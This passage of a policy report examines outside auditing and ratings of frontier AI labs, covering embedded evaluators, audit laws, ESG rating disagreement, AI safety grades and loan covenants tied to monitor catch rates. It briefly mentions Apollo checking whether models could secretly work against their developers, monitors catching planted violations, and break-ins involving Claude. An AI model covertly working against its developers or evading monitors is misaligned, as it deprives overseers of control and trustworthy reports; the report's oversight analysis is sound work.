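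OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge in September by promising embedded evaluators with the same employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each assessor some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on what the assessment needs.

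METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehavior that OpenAI's monitors missed. But if the most worrying behavior occurred in a smaller run, METR might never see it. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR's staff can follow a lead into most other parts of the company.

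Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, whether training encouraged this, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is partly reasonable, because auditors normally look for evidence beyond what an employee tells them. But if Apollo can't establish an employee's warning independently, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined.

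Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but an investor shouldn't treat it as an independent check. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so the assessors may get broader access later.

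### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Labs can currently decide whether to let auditors in, but Illinois's Senate Bill 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill became law in July 2026 and is the first state law with such a requirement. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

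Critics can fairly ask what standards the auditors will check against. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods made results hard to compare. Checking a lab only against its own safety framework would reward vague promises, much as California's law does.

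The history of accounting suggests that lawmakers needn't wait for a complete standard before requiring safety audits. Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies selling new securities in 1933, when auditors did not routinely check that a company's inventory existed. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of assets, including inventory in warehouses it didn't have. The accounting profession then made physical checks of inventory a normal part of an audit. AI labs' auditors could likewise begin with specific claims, such as incident counts and overdue fixes, and add harder subjects as methods improve. Starting early means the first audits will miss things, so auditors should state plainly what they did not check.

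A shortage of auditors may be harder to solve than a lack of standards. SecureBio needed two months of questions and answers to review one section of one risk report. If a full audit took ten experts six months, auditing eight labs a year would take 40 full-time experts. That isn't many, but most people who understand frontier models well enough work for labs or used to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, which would protect independence but worsen the shortage at first. They also want an accreditation program for auditors and an oversight body like the one Congress created after Enron.

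Outside evaluators also need funding. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. The Gujarat experiment suggests judging any such proposal by whether the lab can still choose the auditor or influence the fee. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from labs can depend on them. METR runs on donations, but it uses access and computing credits from labs, and it would have much less to publish without that access.

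### Leaks and false comfort

Any outsider a lab lets in could leak its secrets or attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

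These incidents justify limiting what evaluators take away, but not keeping them out. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers involved know which developer's model they are testing. Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work separate from the rest of METR. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers under similar controls.

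Secrecy also makes redactions hard to challenge. When Anthropic decides that a passage falls into a protected category, the only other people who have read it are bound by the same contract. METR can object in public but can't show readers the passage. A better rule would let a neutral referee, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, read the passage and decide whether it qualifies.

An audit can also make people feel safer than they should. On October 20, METR published a review of the part about misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. A headline such as "outside experts agree that risk is low" would be accurate but misleading,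 because the reassurance would weaken as models became more capable.

For the same reason, auditors should state when their conclusions stop applying. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to expire automatically if any assumption no longer holds. An investor could then see that an opinion from July didn't cover a model the lab released in September.

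### A qualified opinion on one claim

Here is how an auditor might report on the lab that claimed a catch rate of 70%. The lab and all the figures are imaginary.

> We examined the company's claim that its monitors caught 70% of planted violations from July 1 to September 30, 2026. We checked the records of all 200 drills and planted 100 more violations ourselves, and the monitors caught 66 of ours. The company did not let us test the systems its researchers use to train new models, which account for 22% of its agent use, and its own drills also left them out. In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated in all material respects, except for the possible effect of those systems. This opinion does not cover real violations, which may be harder to catch than planted ones, and it lapses if the company replaces its monitors or gives its agents a more capable model. We recommend that the company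 open the research systems to us by December 31. An independent fund chose us and paid our fee.

The opinion is qualified because the problem is serious but confined to one part of the company. If the untested systems accounted for 80% of agent use, the auditor should issue a disclaimer, since the drills would provide little evidence about the company as a whole.

The insurer can estimate how much the gap matters by assuming that violations are spread evenly across the lab's agent use. If the monitors catch nothing on the untested systems, the overall catch rate is 0.78 × 70%, or about 55%. If they catch everything there, it is 55% + 22%, or about 77%. The lab knows much better than the insurer which figure is closer to the truth. If the lab still refuses to open those systems after December 31, the insurer should set its price as though the rate were 55%.

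## Common standards and ratings: what ESG reporting shows

An auditor can tell an investor whether a lab's monitors really caught 70% of planted violations, but the investor can compare that result with another lab's only if both labs measure the same thing. Companies have been trying for about 25 years to make their environmental, social and governance (ESG) information comparable. The effort has produced detailed standards and a large ratings industry, but less agreement than investors hoped for.

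### Whose interests decide what a company reports

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American nonprofit founded in 2011, wrote a separate standard for each industry because different issues matter in each. Water use, for example, matters far more to a brewer than to a bank. In 2018, SASB published standards for 77 industries, each with a short list of topics likely to affect a typical company's finances and ways to measure them. The closest match for an AI lab is the software standard, which covers subjects such as energy use, data breaches and service outages, but not whether a lab's models can help someone build a weapon.

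The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) took over SASB's standards in 2022. It is part of the foundation responsible for the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use. Under its first two standards, issued in June 2023, companies are to disclose any sustainability information that could reasonably be expected to influence investors and lenders, and to consider SASB's topics when deciding what to disclose. The standards are binding only where a government adopts them. By mid-2025, 36 jurisdictions had adopted them or were taking steps to do so, but the United States was not among them.

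The European Union chose a wider test, called double materiality. A company must report on a subject if that subject significantly affects the company's finances, or if the company significantly affects people or the environment. Suppose a lab has $20 billion in revenue. Criminals use its model to steal $200 million from hospitals, and the lab loses $1 million in sales as a result. An investor might reasonably ignore the lost sales, which are 0.005% of revenue. Under double materiality, the lab would still have to report on the misuse because the hospitals lost $200 million.

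Harm to others often reaches the company eventually through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, as supporters of the investor-only test argue, but the hospitals may never find out which model the criminals used. Shareholders would also escape much of the loss from the largest disasters, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a lab worth $500 billion caused a disaster costing $5 trillion, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the damage. Double materiality is therefore the better test for frontier AI, at least for deciding which dangers a lab has to report on.

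### Retreat in Washington and Brussels

The SEC tried to standardize one part of ESG reporting when it adopted climate disclosure rules by a 3–2 vote in March 2024. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rules within a month. It stopped defending them in March 2025 and proposed to withdraw them on May 29, 2026 (SEC, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Public pension managers objected that the disclosures provide valuable information that isn't always available elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The SEC does not appear to have made a final decision by early December, but the rules have never been in force. If they are withdrawn, companies would still have to disclose climate matters that are material under the ordinary rules (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

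The SEC now argues that the climate rules exceeded its legal authority, and that such detailed requirements conflict with judging materiality by each company's circumstances. A rule that made every AI lab publish its monitors' catch rate would face the same objections. The courts may not settle soon whether the SEC had that authority, since DLA Piper (2026) expects that the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, could dismiss it as moot if the SEC withdraws the rules first.

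California passed its own climate disclosure laws in 2023, and business groups challenged them as compelled speech. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably violates the First Amendment by requiring companies to report indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) called the decision a partial victory for the business groups.

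The ruling did not concern AI, and a court might treat safety disclosures differently. But a count of incidents resembles the emissions reports the court allowed, while a lab's written assessment of its catastrophic risks is more like the risk reports it blocked. Lawmakers who want disclosure rules to last should require both counts and written assessments, in separate provisions, so that a court can strike down one and leave the other.

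The EU has reduced its ESG reporting requirements. Under changes agreed in December 2025 and adopted early in 2026, only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue have to report. That exempts most of the roughly 50,000 companies the original law would have covered. The EU kept double materiality but dropped its plan for compulsory industry-specific standards, so AI labs won't get their own standard through this law.

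This retreat was partly political and partly a reaction to the amount of work involved. The EU's first set of standards contained more than 1,000 data points, although a company could omit those it judged immaterial. A standard for AI safety would be easier to defend if it started with half a dozen figures.

### Why ESG raters disagree

Few investors read sustainability reports themselves, and many buy ratings from agencies that turn the data into a score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave the same 924 companies in 2014.

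The correlations between pairs of ESG rating agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For credit ratings, the correlation is 0.99. One agency's ESG scores typically accounted for only about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54 squared). Some companies in the top 10% at Sustainalytics were below average at other agencies.

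To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. This let them separate three causes of disagreement: which categories an agency includes (scope), which indicators it uses within a category (measurement), and how much each category counts toward the total (weight).

Measurement caused 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. Two agencies might measure labor practices differently, for example, if one looked at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits by employees. The agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board. The correlation for that category was 0.59.

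Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company tended to score it well in every category. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after the researchers accounted for the company and the category.

Credit ratings agree so closely partly because they all estimate the likelihood of a clearly defined event, a borrower's default. Nobody has defined an equivalent event for ESG. Credit rating agencies also get much the same figures from standard accounts.

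But raters who use the same data and assumptions can agree and still be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies broadly agreed that thousands of mortgage securities were almost free of risk. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

### Two labs in opposite order

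Suppose two imaginary labs have the following results, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the published monitoring policy | 90 | 50 |
| Share of planted violations that monitors catch | 50 | 85 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 80 | 40 |
| Security of the model weights | 60 | 70 |

One rater, Paula, judges monitoring by the published policy and averages that score with those for whistleblower protection and security. She gives Lab A (90 + 80 + 60) / 3 = 76.7 and Lab B (50 + 40 + 70) / 3 = 53.3. Another rater, Tom, judges monitoring by the catch rate and leaves out whistleblower protection. He gives Lab A (50 + 60) / 2 = 55 and Lab B (85 + 70) / 2 = 77.5. Both raters' calculations are correct, and each lab can advertise that an independent rater ranked it first.

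If Paula switches to the catch rate and changes nothing else, her scores become 63.3 for Lab A and 65 for Lab B, and she and Tom rank the labs in the same order. Agreeing on scope doesn't have this effect. If Paula drops whistleblowers, Lab A still leads by 75 to 60, and if Tom adds them instead, Lab B still leads by 65 to 63.3. Changing the weights won't easily produce agreement either. If Paula counts security twice, Lab A still leads by 72.5 to 57.5.

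The numbers are invented, but they match what happened in ESG. Much of the disagreement between raters comes from how they measure the same subjects, although in public they argue about which subjects matter most.

### Whether better scores mean better results

Even if raters agreed, an investor would want to know whether a high score predicts anything. The best-known evidence for ESG is *Corporate Sustainability: First Evidence on Materiality* (2016), by Mozaffar Khan, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon. They used SASB's industry lists to classify KLD's indicators as material or immaterial for each company. Companies with good scores on material topics went on to earn significantly higher stock returns than companies with poor ones, while good scores on immaterial topics made no significant difference. Supporters of industry-specific standards welcomed the result, and fund managers cited the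 paper widely.

Luca Berchicci and Andrew King reanalyzed the result in *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality* (2022). Such a study involves many defensible choices, such as which years to include, how to match topics to industries and what else to adjust for. Berchicci and King reran the analysis with many combinations of these choices and concluded that the original finding was probably a statistical artifact.

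Researchers can get a false positive without being dishonest. If there is no real effect, a single test at the usual 5% significance level still has a 5% chance of showing one. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The link between ESG scores and stock returns is still disputed. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found a signal in the scores despite the noise, especially in that link. But the reanalysis makes it unwise to promise investors higher returns from choosing companies with better scores. Stock returns are also a poor test of safety, because a lab could profit for years from risking other people's lives.

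There is better evidence that compulsory reporting changes what companies do. American mines became safer after their owners had to include safety records in their securities filings. From 2013, companies incorporated and listed in the United Kingdom had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (2021), Benedikt Downar, Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues found that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

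Starting in the late 1990s, larger water utilities in Massachusetts had to mail customers a yearly report on water quality. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead estimated in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) that this cut the utilities' violations of drinking water rules by 30% to 44%. In all three cases, the company had to publish particular facts instead of an overall grade, and regulators already had rules about what counted as a citation, a ton of emissions or a violation.

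Reporting can also make things worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients by surgeon and hospital. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up with worse outcomes and more expensive care. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but doctors could see signs of risk that the formula left out. An AI lab could respond similarly to a published incident rate, by moving its riskiest work to systems that the rate doesn't cover.

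### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the most prominent public rating of AI companies. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute converts the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, averages the experts' grades in each area, and then averages the six areas to get the overall score.

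The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered eight companies. Eight reviewers used 35 indicators and evidence gathered up to November 8. The summer edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), added the French company Mistral. Seven reviewers used 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
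| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C should matter little to an investor, because its score fell by only 0.03 and happened to cross the boundary at 2.3. The change is so small that the summer edition's written results still list OpenAI at C+, while the table beside them lists it at C.

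A change in the panel could easily cause a larger movement. Two reviewers left between the editions and one joined. Suppose four people grade an area, and a new reviewer is one full letter stricter than the person they replaced. The area's score falls by 1/4 = 0.25, and the overall score falls by 0.25/6, or about 0.04, even if the company hasn't changed. By this standard, the leading three companies' scores effectively didn't change. The declines at xAI and DeepSeek were more than ten times as large, so they probably reflect more than a change in reviewers.

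Anthropic's overall grade didn't change, but its grades in all six areas did. It fell from B to C+ on risk assessment and from A− to B+ on information sharing, and rose in the other four. Surprisingly, its safety framework grade rose from C+ to B− in the edition that followed its withdrawal of its promise to stop unsafe development whatever its rivals did. One reviewer wrote that this withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", while the panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. Both views may be right, but readers can't learn either from the B− alone.

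### What the reviewers could not see

The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's index, which the institute acknowledges, is that it relies mostly on public information. The institute can't verify what companies say, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also sends companies a voluntary survey about unpublished matters such as whistleblower policies, but only five of the nine companies answered in 2026.

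Answering the survey may help a company's grade. Meta didn't answer in 2025 but did in 2026, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh. Survey responses can't explain all of this, since reviewers also praised Meta's new safety framework and criticized xAI over sexualized images made with Grok. But responding is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that explains its practices gives reviewers more to credit. It is reasonable to treat not responding as a bad sign, but this means a company's score can fall because reviewers have less information, even if the company is no less safe.

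The break-ins of 2026 are a harder test. Claude's first break-ins came before the June 3 cutoff, but Anthropic discovered them only afterward, so the reviewers who gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company could not have learned of them from public documents. An evaluator working inside the company might have found the records.

The index also reflects the views of its publisher, the Future of Life Institute. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company might decline to sign because it disagrees about policy, and an investor would learn little from that about how well the company monitors its models. Credit agencies, by contrast, have an incentive to be lenient because the borrowers they rate pay them. The institute's reviewers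 are independent experts, and its indicators are public, so readers can at least discount the parts they disagree with.

### Comparing the index with other ratings

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and the models' effects once people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also made many of the indicators more demanding. That year, IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

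SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies' published frameworks follow good practice in risk management. In 2025, its highest score was only 35%, for Anthropic's framework. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the table uses the 2025 scores because they are closer in time to the other two ratings. It shows the rank and score of each of the five companies that all three ratings covered.

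| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (46) | 1 (35%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 3 (35) | 2 (33%) |
| Google | 3 (2.08) | 2 (41) | 4 (20%) |
| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 5 (14) | 5 (18%) |
| Meta | 5 (1.10) | 4 (31) | 3 (22%) |

The rankings agree fairly well. The rank correlation is 0.8 between the two indexes and 0.7 between each index and SaferAI, which looks better than the average of 0.54 among ESG agencies. But five companies are too few to be confident, because two raters ordering them at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The raters agree mainly about which company is first, and they disagree about whether Google or Meta manages risk better.

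The three ratings aren't independent of each other either. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, although its own reviewers decide the grades. All three depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. If a company writes an excellent policy and ignores it, all three could overrate the company, as the credit agencies overrated mortgage securities.

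An investor can conclude from the ratings, with some confidence, that Anthropic publishes more about safety than xAI and has a more developed safety framework. That is useful because a company that publishes little is hard to hold to account. The ratings are much weaker evidence about which company is more likely to cause a serious accident.

### Credit for paperwork and for capability

Critics often complain that safety ratings reward paperwork. IBM's score of 95 on the Transparency Index is a good example. Its models are well documented but much less capable than the leading labs' models, so they pose different dangers. IBM's and Anthropic's scores don't show that IBM is twice as safe, and the Transparency Index doesn't claim to measure safety.

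The criticism applies to the AI Safety Index too, though less strongly. Four of its 37 indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and another covers major incidents. Most of the rest concern policies, research, disclosures and testing procedures. Documents have some value as evidence. A company without a whistleblower policy probably isn't handling complaints well, and a written threshold gives outsiders something to check. But the summer reviewers found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers did not match their policies, and they marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it.

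Using more benchmark results would not necessarily fix the problem, because some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A lab could therefore raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and report the increase as progress on safety.

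A rater can correct for the tendency of safety scores to rise with capability. Suppose that across existing models, each extra point of capability usually comes with 0.8 points on a safety benchmark. A new model scores 20 points higher on capability and 18 points higher on safety than the one before it. The rater would expect 0.8 × 20 = 16 of the 18 points from capability alone, so only two are evidence of additional safety work.

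The other 16 points can still be worth having, since users benefit from a more truthful model whatever the cause. But the correction matters to an investor who wants to know how seriously a lab takes safety. Some dangers also grow with capability. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on a benchmark that counts knowledge useful for building weapons as a danger. A rater who averages that benchmark with one for truthfulness could report that a model is as safe as its predecessor, even though it has become more dangerous as well as more truthful.

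### One grade or several figures

A single grade has advantages. Most people won't read 37 indicators, but they understand a C+, and journalists will report it. With a single grade, a company can't advertise its best result and leave out the rest. Lenders can also write a grade into a contract, as they do with credit ratings. Berg and colleagues warn that when ESG scores conflict, companies get mixed signals about what to improve and may do less as a result, a problem that one accepted grade would avoid.

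The letter grades that Los Angeles restaurants had to display in their windows from 1998 were for years the standard example of successful grading. They may have helped, but the best evidence for them no longer holds. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that a record salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, and that illness then also fell in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

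The strongest objection to a single grade is that a company can offset a serious weakness with an unrelated strength. A good whistleblower policy does not make stolen model weights less dangerous. In the summer index, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offset its D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that may match or exceed human abilities. One alternative is to give each company the lowest of its six grades. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. This prevents offsetting but loses most of the information, because Meta would look no better than Mistral.

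A small table of separate measures avoids both problems. It might list the number of serious incidents, the monitors' catch rate, the number of overdue fixes, the exceptions a lab made to its own framework, and the most recent audit opinion. An insurer that pays for break-ins and a pension fund that worries about catastrophes could weight the figures differently. However, every company will probably look good on some measure, so readers need to see all the rows every time, in the same order, with a blank wherever a lab did not report.

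Raters could still calculate grades from such a table. Berg, Jay and colleagues argue against standardizing the ESG ratings themselves, because doing so would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and researchers would have less reason to improve. Standardizing the underlying figures is a better idea. Weights accounted for only 6% of the disagreement among ESG raters. If labs published the same few figures with the same definitions, raters could therefore weight them as they liked and would probably still agree far more than they do now.

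The Future of Life Institute could make its grades more informative, without waiting for labs to agree on anything, by publishing each reviewer's grades without names. It keeps these grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure but also prevents outsiders from checking for the rater effect that distorted ESG scores. A company averages 2.0 whether six reviewers all give it a C or three give it an A and three give it an F, but in the second case an investor would want to know what the three who gave it an F had noticed.

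## How investors, customers and insurers act on safety information

A pension fund, a bank, a hospital and an insurer would each look for something different in the same table of a lab's safety figures.

| Outsider | Decision | Most useful information | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Whether to buy or sell, and how to vote | The trend in serious incidents, exceptions to the framework, and who can stop a release | Pay less, sell, vote or sue |
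| Lender | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Weaknesses that could cut the lab's income before the loan falls due | Charge more or add a covenant |
| Customer | How much access to give a lab's agents | Incidents at other customers, and how soon the lab reported them | Limit access, demand notice or switch supplier |
| Insurer | Whether to offer cover, and at what price | Total incidents, the monitors' catch rate, and how many clients use the same model | Raise the premium, cap the payout or exclude AI |

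Customers may recover little of their losses after a supplier's product fails. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. A customer with such a contract has to protect itself before a failure happens.

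A hospital that lets a lab's agents into its systems should ask the lab to report, within a day or so, any serious incident involving the same model, including incidents at other customers. The hospital can't count on noticing a break-in itself, since the first two organizations that Anthropic contacted in July 2026 had noticed nothing. The contract should also require notice before the lab changes the model, and let the hospital end the contract without penalty if the lab hides an incident. European banks already have some of these protections, because since January 2025 EU rules have required their contracts with important technology suppliers to include inspection rights, help with incidents and a right to end the contract. A small clinic, though, usually has to accept the lab's standard terms.

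### A covenant that doesn't punish looking

Lenders already tie some interest rates to measures that aren't financial. The Italian power company Enel sold bonds that would pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest if it emitted more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour in 2023. It emitted 160 grams, which it blamed on a government request to burn more coal during the gas crisis, but the rate still rose on roughly €10 billion of bonds. The extra interest is about €25 million a year, which a company with a yearly profit of more than €3 billion can easily afford.

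A safety covenant could work the same way, but the most obvious measure, a limit on reported incidents, would give labs a reason to keep bad monitors. Suppose a bank lends a lab $2 billion on condition that it reports no more than three serious incidents a quarter. The lab has six, but its monitors catch only half of them, so it reports three and complies. If it then installs better monitors that catch five of the six, it breaks the covenant, even though its agents are no more dangerous than before.

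The bank could divide the reported incidents by the catch rate, which gives six in both cases. But the lab could then gain by exaggerating its catch rate, so somebody else has to measure it. A better covenant might read as follows:

> Each quarter, an auditor whom the lender chooses will plant at least 200 violations and report what share of them the borrower's monitors caught. The monitors must catch at least 60%. If they catch less, the borrower has 60 days to repair them, and the auditor will then repeat the drill. If they still catch less than 60%, the interest rate will rise by one percentage point and the borrower may not draw more of the loan until it passes a drill. Real incidents that the borrower finds and promptly reports will not count against it. If the borrower hides or alters records, the lender may demand immediate repayment.

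The 60 days give the lab time for repairs and protect it from bad luck. If its monitors catch 65% of violations on average, it will still score below 60% in about 6% of drills of this size, but it will fail two in a row only about 0.4% of the time.

One percentage point on $2 billion is $20 million a year, which a large lab would hardly notice. Losing access to the rest of the loan would hurt much more if the lab were in the middle of building data centers.

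Concealment carries the harshest penalty because borrowers do manipulate the figures their covenants depend on. *Debt Covenant Violation and Manipulation of Accruals* (Mark DeFond and James Jiambalvo, 1994) studied 94 companies that had broken a covenant and found signs that they had inflated their profits in the year before. A lab could cheat more subtly by tuning its monitors to recognize the auditor's planted test cases, so the auditor would need new ones every quarter.

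The lender may also be reluctant to enforce its rights. Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner's *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (2002) found that companies broke covenants in about 30% of the loans examined, often without being in serious financial trouble. Lenders commonly waive such breaches. The lab may reasonably guess that the bank won't demand repayment if that would bankrupt the lab and cost the bank most of its $2 billion. The rise in interest is a more believable threat because the bank gains from it.

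### What a production limit cost Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. Investigators found that the panel had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held it in place. On January 24, the Federal Aviation Administration said it would not let Boeing expand 737 MAX production, which limited the company to 38 aircraft a month.

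That May, Boeing gave the FAA a plan with six measures of the health of its factories, including hours of rework per aircraft, parts shortages, employee proficiency, and how much work was unfinished when an aircraft left the assembly line. The FAA tracked the measures and put more inspectors in the factories. In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, it raised the limit to 42 a month. Boeing then planned to reach 47 in 2026 and to make any further increases in steps of five, at least six months apart.

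If airlines pay about $50 million for each 737 MAX, four more aircraft a month would bring Boeing $2.4 billion a year in revenue (4 × 12 × $50 million). In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the blowout. Managers who wanted more money for inspections could make a far stronger case by citing the revenue than by citing the fine.

But the limit had little direct effect for more than a year, because Boeing's own quality problems and a seven-week strike kept output below 38 a month until about the middle of 2025. It held back production only in the last few months before the FAA raised it. The case is therefore weak evidence that the limit made Boeing's aircraft safer, but better evidence that a regulator can link growth to safety measures in a way that investors understand. Analysts with no knowledge of aircraft manufacturing could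 put a limit of 38 or 42 into a forecast, even though Boeing did not publish full results for the six measures behind the decision.

A similar rule for a lab might limit the hours of unsupervised agent use it can sell until its monitors reach an agreed catch rate. The FAA could limit Boeing's production because Boeing needs the agency's approval to build aircraft for sale. No American agency has comparable power over AI models, but a large customer or cloud provider could write a smaller version of the rule into its contract with the lab.

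### Nuclear plants that insure each other

Safety reviews can affect the price of insurance, as they do for American nuclear plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other plants. The team spends weeks watching how people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the ratings with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures the plants against damage and long shutdowns and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

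NEIL belongs to the companies it insures. If claims exhaust its funds, it can charge each company up to about ten times its annual premium. The owner of a well-run plant in Georgia can therefore lose money because of a badly run plant in Ohio, which gives that owner a reason to send good people to the reviews.

In March 1987, federal regulators shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been warning the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about the plant for years. In January 1988, INPO's president wrote to the company's directors that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind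 it. INPO's warnings had achieved little at Peach Bottom until the government closed the plant.

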